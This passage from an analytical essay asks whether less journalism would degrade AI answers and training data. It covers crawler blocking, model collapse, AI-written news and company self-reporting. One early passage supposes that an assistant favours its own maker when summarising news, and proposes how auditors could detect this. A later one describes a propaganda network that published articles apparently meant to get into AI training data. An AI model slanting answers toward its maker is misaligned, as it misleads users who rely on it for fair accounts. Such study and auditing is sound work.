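An assistant's ordinary mistakes would weaken a newspaper's influence even if they favoured nobody. In the model above, if a newspaper is right 90% of the time and an assistant reverses one in ten of its findings, the assistant's readers get the right verdict 82% of the time, including the cases where the two errors cancel out. Safe development would then be worthwhile only if at least 39% of users relied on those findings, up from 31%. Real errors are rarely complete reversals, and vague answers might be more common than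 false ones.

Bias in favour of the assistant's own maker would be harder to detect, because stories about different companies aren't equally easy to summarise. Auditors could deal with this by asking several assistants about the same stories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they check how often each answer includes the main criticism that reporters had made:

| | Stories about OpenAI | Stories about Google | Difference |
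|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70% | 80% | −10 points |
| Gemini | 75% | 75% | 0 |

ChatGPT scores 10 points lower on stories about OpenAI than on stories about Google, while Gemini scores equally well on both, so the complexity of the OpenAI stories is unlikely to explain ChatGPT's lower score. This difference between the assistants still wouldn't show which one was biased, since Gemini might be biased toward Google. Adding an assistant from a company that appears in neither set of stories would help settle this.

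This kind of bias could be unintentional. An assistant that used whatever it could read for free would rely too much on companies' press releases, including those of its maker's competitors. Auditors could distinguish this from favouritism by checking whether the assistant treated every company gently or only its maker.

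## Whether less reporting would worsen the data AI systems learn from

An AI system can get news from articles in its training data, the text a model learns from before its release, or from pages it retrieves when somebody asks a question. A model trained without last month's news can still answer questions about it by searching the web. But if no reporter covered an event, both the training data and the web may lack information about it.

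The fifth claim in the chain is that less reporting would make this data worse. Most of the evidence, however, is about existing articles that publishers stop AI companies from collecting.

### How much of the training data is news

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) used AI models to sort a cleaned sample of the archive by type of page, and measured each type in tokens, the words and parts of words that models process. They also looked at what remained after two quality filters. FineWeb-Edu favours educational text, and DCLM favours text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

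| Type of page | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Long reads, profiles, essays and similar nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Announcements by companies and other organisations | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |

Both filters reduced the share of ordinary news but greatly increased the share of long nonfiction, which probably includes many investigations. The 9.0% figure counts rewritten agency stories as news articles, so it doesn't measure original reporting.

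Reliable outlets may supply a much smaller share of AI training data than they used to. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that outlets rated highly factual by Media Bias/Fact Check supplied 0.46% of the tokens in the 2020 release of FineWeb, a large dataset drawn from Common Crawl, and 0.26% in the 2025 release. Both figures are low partly because they exclude every outlet the site hasn't rated. Many of the highly factual outlets blocked AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, between the two releases, but the comparison can't show that blocking caused the fall. The paper also reports that highly partisan sites gained share, with estimates of the relative increase ranging from 12% to 55%.

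### What happens when researchers remove the news

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. The researchers trained three small models on 100 billion tokens each. For the first, they drew on all of FineWeb-Edu. For the second, they left out sites that had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025. For the third, they also removed the sites of 1,158 news publishers, which cut the text by about another 4%.

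| Training data | Average score on ten general tests | Score on questions about New York Times articles |
|---|---|---|
| All pages | 42.5 | 28.9 |
| Without sites that block AI crawlers | 42.8 | 27.5 |
| Also without news sites | 42.6 | 27.3 |

Removing the news had no noticeable effect on the general tests. The third model also did no worse on questions about political claims and facts that change over time, where news should help most. Fan and colleagues conclude that newspaper articles may matter less than people expect.

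Scores on the New York Times questions fell by 1.6 points, which Fan and colleagues treat as a loss of specific knowledge. But there were only 1,000 questions, so a drop that size could easily be due to chance. If each question had four options, guessing would score about 25, so even the first model did little better than guessing. A larger model would have started with a higher score, which could have fallen further.

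The experiment also left much of the newspapers' reporting in the data. Excluding the sites that block crawlers reduced the share of documents containing a 50-word match with a New York Times article from 0.354% to 0.267%. About three-quarters of the matches remained, many in republished articles. Those copies would not exist if the Times had not done the reporting. The experiment is good evidence that blocking does little harm to a model's general abilities, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if newsrooms reported less.

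News seems to matter more in languages with less text online. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) took a model they had trained mainly on Norwegian text and trained it further on nine billion words of newspapers. Its average score rose by 6.4%. Further training on fiction lowered the score by 1.4%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. But when they started from an existing model trained mostly on English, adding copyrighted books and newspapers made very little difference.

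In *Reading the News*, Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) found a larger effect on factual knowledge. They further trained an existing model on a mixture that was 70% Swedish news, using 14.6 million articles from the publisher Bonnier News, where Borggren works. In the best version, the model's score on questions about Sweden doubled from 20.6 to 42.2, while its average on general Swedish tests fell from 58.7 to 57.4. Some of the gain may have come from other Swedish text in the mixture, such as Wikipedia. A developer who looked only at the general tests would have concluded that the news slightly harmed the model.

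*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested individual facts. When the researchers removed every Persian passage that mentioned a fact's subject (8.5% of the Persian text), the model's recall fell. They compared this with removing 7.8% of the text at random and concluded that the drop came from the missing evidence, not the smaller amount of text. Removing only the passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer wasn't enough to stop the model from recalling a fact.

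Models can sometimes infer a fact from related material. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) calls a fact "inferred" if a model retrained without the relevant Wikipedia article still gets it right, and "unique" if the model gets it wrong. A model trained on text about a region might correctly predict which party won a town's election there, but it couldn't predict that the mayor had awarded a contract to a cousin. Investigative reporting mostly produces unique facts.

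### How much news is closed to AI crawlers

Publishers began blocking AI crawlers in large numbers in 2023 to control the use of their work, though this may have reduced their traffic. Most do it through robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site crawlers may visit. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) examined the sites behind three major training datasets. By April 2024, sites that fully blocked at least one of the crawlers the study tracked supplied 5–7% of the tokens, up from about 1% in mid-2023. Among the largest sources, the blocked share of news tokens had risen from 3% to nearly 45% in a year.

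*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that the share of reputable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Only 9.1% of misinformation sites blocked any. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in September 2025, 55% of highly factual outlets but only 4% of outlets with a poor record on facts blocked GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI.

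This gap can change the mix of available pages even if nobody publishes less. Suppose a subject has 100 reliable pages and 10 unreliable ones. If outlets block GPTBot at the rates above, about 45 reliable pages and 10 unreliable ones remain, so the unreliable share rises from 9% to 18%.

Developers lose less than these figures suggest. When a site blocks Common Crawl, the copies already made stay in the archive. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimate that over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from sites that now block Common Crawl from those pages. Developers therefore lose mostly new articles. Some publishers also block most AI companies but allow one that pays them. The Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde, for example, allowed OpenAI's crawlers while blocking others.

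Publishers are more willing to let crawlers fetch pages for AI search than for training. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), a report by Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, found that five sites blocked OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, for each one that explicitly allowed it. For OpenAI's search crawler, the ratio was two to one. But publishers can't always allow one use and block the other. According to *terms.txt* (2026), more than a third of identified crawler requests come from bots with more than one purpose, so a rule meant to prevent training can also remove a site from search.

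### How models lose variety by learning from other models

If newsrooms produce less, a larger share of new text may come from AI. Other sources of human writing, such as Stack Overflow, are shrinking too. This could lead to model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lose variety and accuracy. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) credits the idea to Shumailov and colleagues, who published their best-known paper on it in 2024.

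The simplest example uses a normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose we have 100 measurements. Our "model" is just their mean and variance (how spread out they are). We calculate both, draw 100 new measurements from the bell curve they describe, throw away the old ones and repeat.

The measurements in a sample are, on average, slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one. If we calculate the variance by dividing by the sample size, n, each round therefore multiplies its expected value by 1 − 1/n. With n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% a round, and after 100 rounds it is about 37% of the original (0.99¹⁰⁰).

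Rare values decline the most. At the start, about one measurement in 22 is more than two standard deviations from the mean. If the mean stayed the same and the variance fell to 37% of its starting value, only about one in 1,000 would be that far away. A standard correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100, stops the average variance across runs from falling, but the variance in a typical run would still drop by almost two-thirds because random errors build up.

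The result is very different if we keep the old measurements. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding synthetic data to the original data, instead of replacing it, can prevent collapse. In our example, the pool contains 100k measurements in round k, and the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/(100k²). The losses soon become too small to matter:

| Rounds | Expected variance if new data replace the old | Expected variance if we keep everything |
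|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 98.4% |

Researchers still disagree about how much protection this gives. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse, and *Context Collapse* (2026) discusses eight definitions that other researchers have identified. Under the strictest definition, any increase in error counts, so even the right-hand column would qualify. Others require performance to fall quickly and severely, or rare cases to disappear.

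Recent research mostly examines how much real data is needed to prevent model collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable for normal distributions when synthetic data completely replace real data, but argues that keeping even 1% of real data changes the outcome. *ForTIFAI* (2025) tests a more realistic case where developers keep adding data but the real share falls from 100% to 15% over six stages. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and cites a proof that stability depends on a sufficient share of real data. Quality control is another defence. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a strong labeller supplies verified answers to synthetic questions before a model trains on them.

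None of these defences would help with news that nobody reported. They address model collapse, which is a loss of variety, whereas less reporting would mainly cause missing facts. If the true mean of our measurements rises after we collect the first 100, keeping those 100 preserves their variety, but a model trained on them will still reflect the old mean. Similarly, a model trained on a century of newspapers could write convincingly about every kind of city council and still have no information about what one of them decided last week.

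### How much news AI already writes

Newspapers themselves now publish AI-written text. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used an AI detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The detector classed 5.2% as fully AI-written and another 4.0% as a mixture of human and AI writing. It reportedly mislabels less than 0.1% of human writing as AI-written, so false alarms can't account for much of this.

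Newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 used AI in 1.7% of their articles, compared with 9.3% at smaller ones. The rate was 16.1% for science and technology, which includes many stories about AI developers. *Echoes of Automation* (2025), which covers more than 40,000 articles published from 2020 to 2024, found that fully AI-written articles had already increased tenfold at local outlets.

These levels are too low for AI-written news to cause model collapse by itself. If news makes up 9% of a training dataset and AI wrote 9% of that news, AI-written news is about 0.8% of the dataset. Other websites may contain far more AI text, but the loss of newsrooms didn't cause that.

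Errors are a more immediate problem. Russell and colleagues found unsupported claims in 41% of the articles that the detector classed as AI-written, and these articles were 8.2 times more likely than human-written ones to contain such claims. Developers can't rely on labels to filter these articles out, because only 7 of the 200 that the researchers checked by hand disclosed the use of AI.

An AI-written article can still contain original reporting. If a reporter spent a day at a planning meeting and had a chatbot turn the notes into a story, the story would give a model facts it couldn't get elsewhere. A person who rewrites a press release adds nothing new. The share of articles written by AI is therefore a poor measure of how many new facts the news supplies.

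### When propaganda is easier to find than reporting

If no reliable outlet has covered a subject, an answer engine may draw on a propaganda site instead. The best-documented attempt to influence AI systems this way is the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 pro-Russian websites that a French government agency exposed in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes later investigations that found the network published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently to get into AI training data rather than to reach human readers. An audit of ten leading chatbots found that they repeated the network's false narratives in about a third of their responses.

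The auditors deliberately asked about known false claims, so the result doesn't mean that a third of ordinary answers contain Russian propaganda. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite another 2025 audit of this type, by the rating company NewsGuard, in which 28% of responses from 11 leading models contained false information.

Blocking known propaganda sites helps only a little. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders checked 2,183 search results in nine languages for support of Russian propaganda narratives. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of the pages that supported one, because the same narratives also appear on mainstream sites. AI models that read the text did better, but the best scored only 0.73 on a scale where 1 means finding every such page with no false alarms.

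These studies show that propaganda reaches search results and chatbots' answers, but none of them compared well-covered subjects with neglected ones, so they don't establish that a lack of reporting was the cause. Researchers could test this by choosing pairs of similar false claims, only one of which reliable outlets had investigated. If answer engines repeated the uninvestigated claims much more often, gaps in reporting would be a likely cause.

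### What archives and synthetic data can't supply

There is a good case that AI developers could manage with less news. They can keep training on archived articles, which don't disappear if a newspaper closes. They can also pay for the reporting they most want and filter out the worst of the rest. The developers of TildeOpen, for example, excluded the Pravda network from their training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for a decline in the educational quality of FineWeb, but the share of text that met the FineWeb-Edu standard rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

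Recent progress in AI also depends less on collecting more human text. Developers generate synthetic data with tools such as the one described in *NeMo Data Designer* (2026). They also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. This works especially well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. A model can become much better at both subjects without training on more journalism.

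These methods can improve a model's reasoning about the facts it has, but they can't supply facts that nobody gathered. A model can find a new proof by reasoning for long enough, but to find out whether a company skipped a safety test last month, somebody has to obtain the test records or talk to a person who was there. Synthetic data can even hide the lack of facts, because a hundred rewritten versions of a company's denial contain more text but no more evidence than the original.

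AI could gather some of the missing facts itself. An AI agent could read every new court filing or the minutes of every planning meeting, which few newsrooms have the staff to do. If such agents worked well, having fewer reporters would do less damage to the data AI systems learn from about anything on the public record. The agents would be less useful for facts that aren't public, such as those the Vox and Reuters investigations revealed.

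Retrieval makes gaps in training data matter less, but it doesn't solve the problem either. If a newspaper reports the skipped safety test tomorrow, an answer engine can find the story without being retrained. The supply of new reporting therefore matters more for retrieval than for training, where a few missing months may barely affect a model's general abilities.

### When a company is the main source on itself

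With fewer reporters, AI systems could still learn from users' posts how chatbots behave, but not what developers decide internally. Before Vox published its story about OpenAI's exit agreements, a larger archive or a better search probably wouldn't have revealed them.

In the unfiltered sample that Wettig and colleagues sorted, there were about 2.6 tokens of news for every token of announcements by organisations. If half of the news disappeared and all the announcements stayed, the ratio would fall to 1.3. The ratio may already be lower in coverage of AI developers, which regularly publish product announcements, technical reports and safety policies, although the study didn't measure that. Quality filters could help with training data, since the DCLM filter cut announcements more sharply than news. But when an answer engine searches for a company's safety policy, the company's own page is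 a reasonable source to retrieve.

Suppose someone asks an answer engine whether a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities before release. The company's website describes its tests in detail. A former employee knows that managers shortened them to meet a deadline, but the reporter who might have found this out has lost their job. The answer engine could summarise the website accurately and cite it correctly but still leave the reader with a false impression, which a fact-checker would not detect by comparing the answer with its sources.

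Licensing could also give some companies' products better access to an investigation than others have. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked in 2025, the Wall Street Journal admitted OpenAI's crawlers and blocked others. If that was still true when the Journal revealed the internal debate at OpenAI before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI could have collected the story directly, while rivals that respected the block would have had to rely on other outlets' accounts. Other outlets quickly repeated the main findings, so the difference was probably small. It would matter more for an exclusive that few others picked up.

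Without training a new model, researchers could measure how much an answer engine's answers about AI developers depend on reporting. They could collect 100 investigations of AI developers and write a question about the main finding of each. The investigations would have to be published after the model's training ended, so that it could not answer from memory. Researchers would put the questions to the answer engine twice, first with all pages available and then without the investigations or any page that repeated their findings. If the second set of answers relied on company statements and omitted the findings, that would be strong evidence for the retrieval half of the fifth claim. If court records, regulators' documents or users' posts supplied the same findings, the claim would be weaker.
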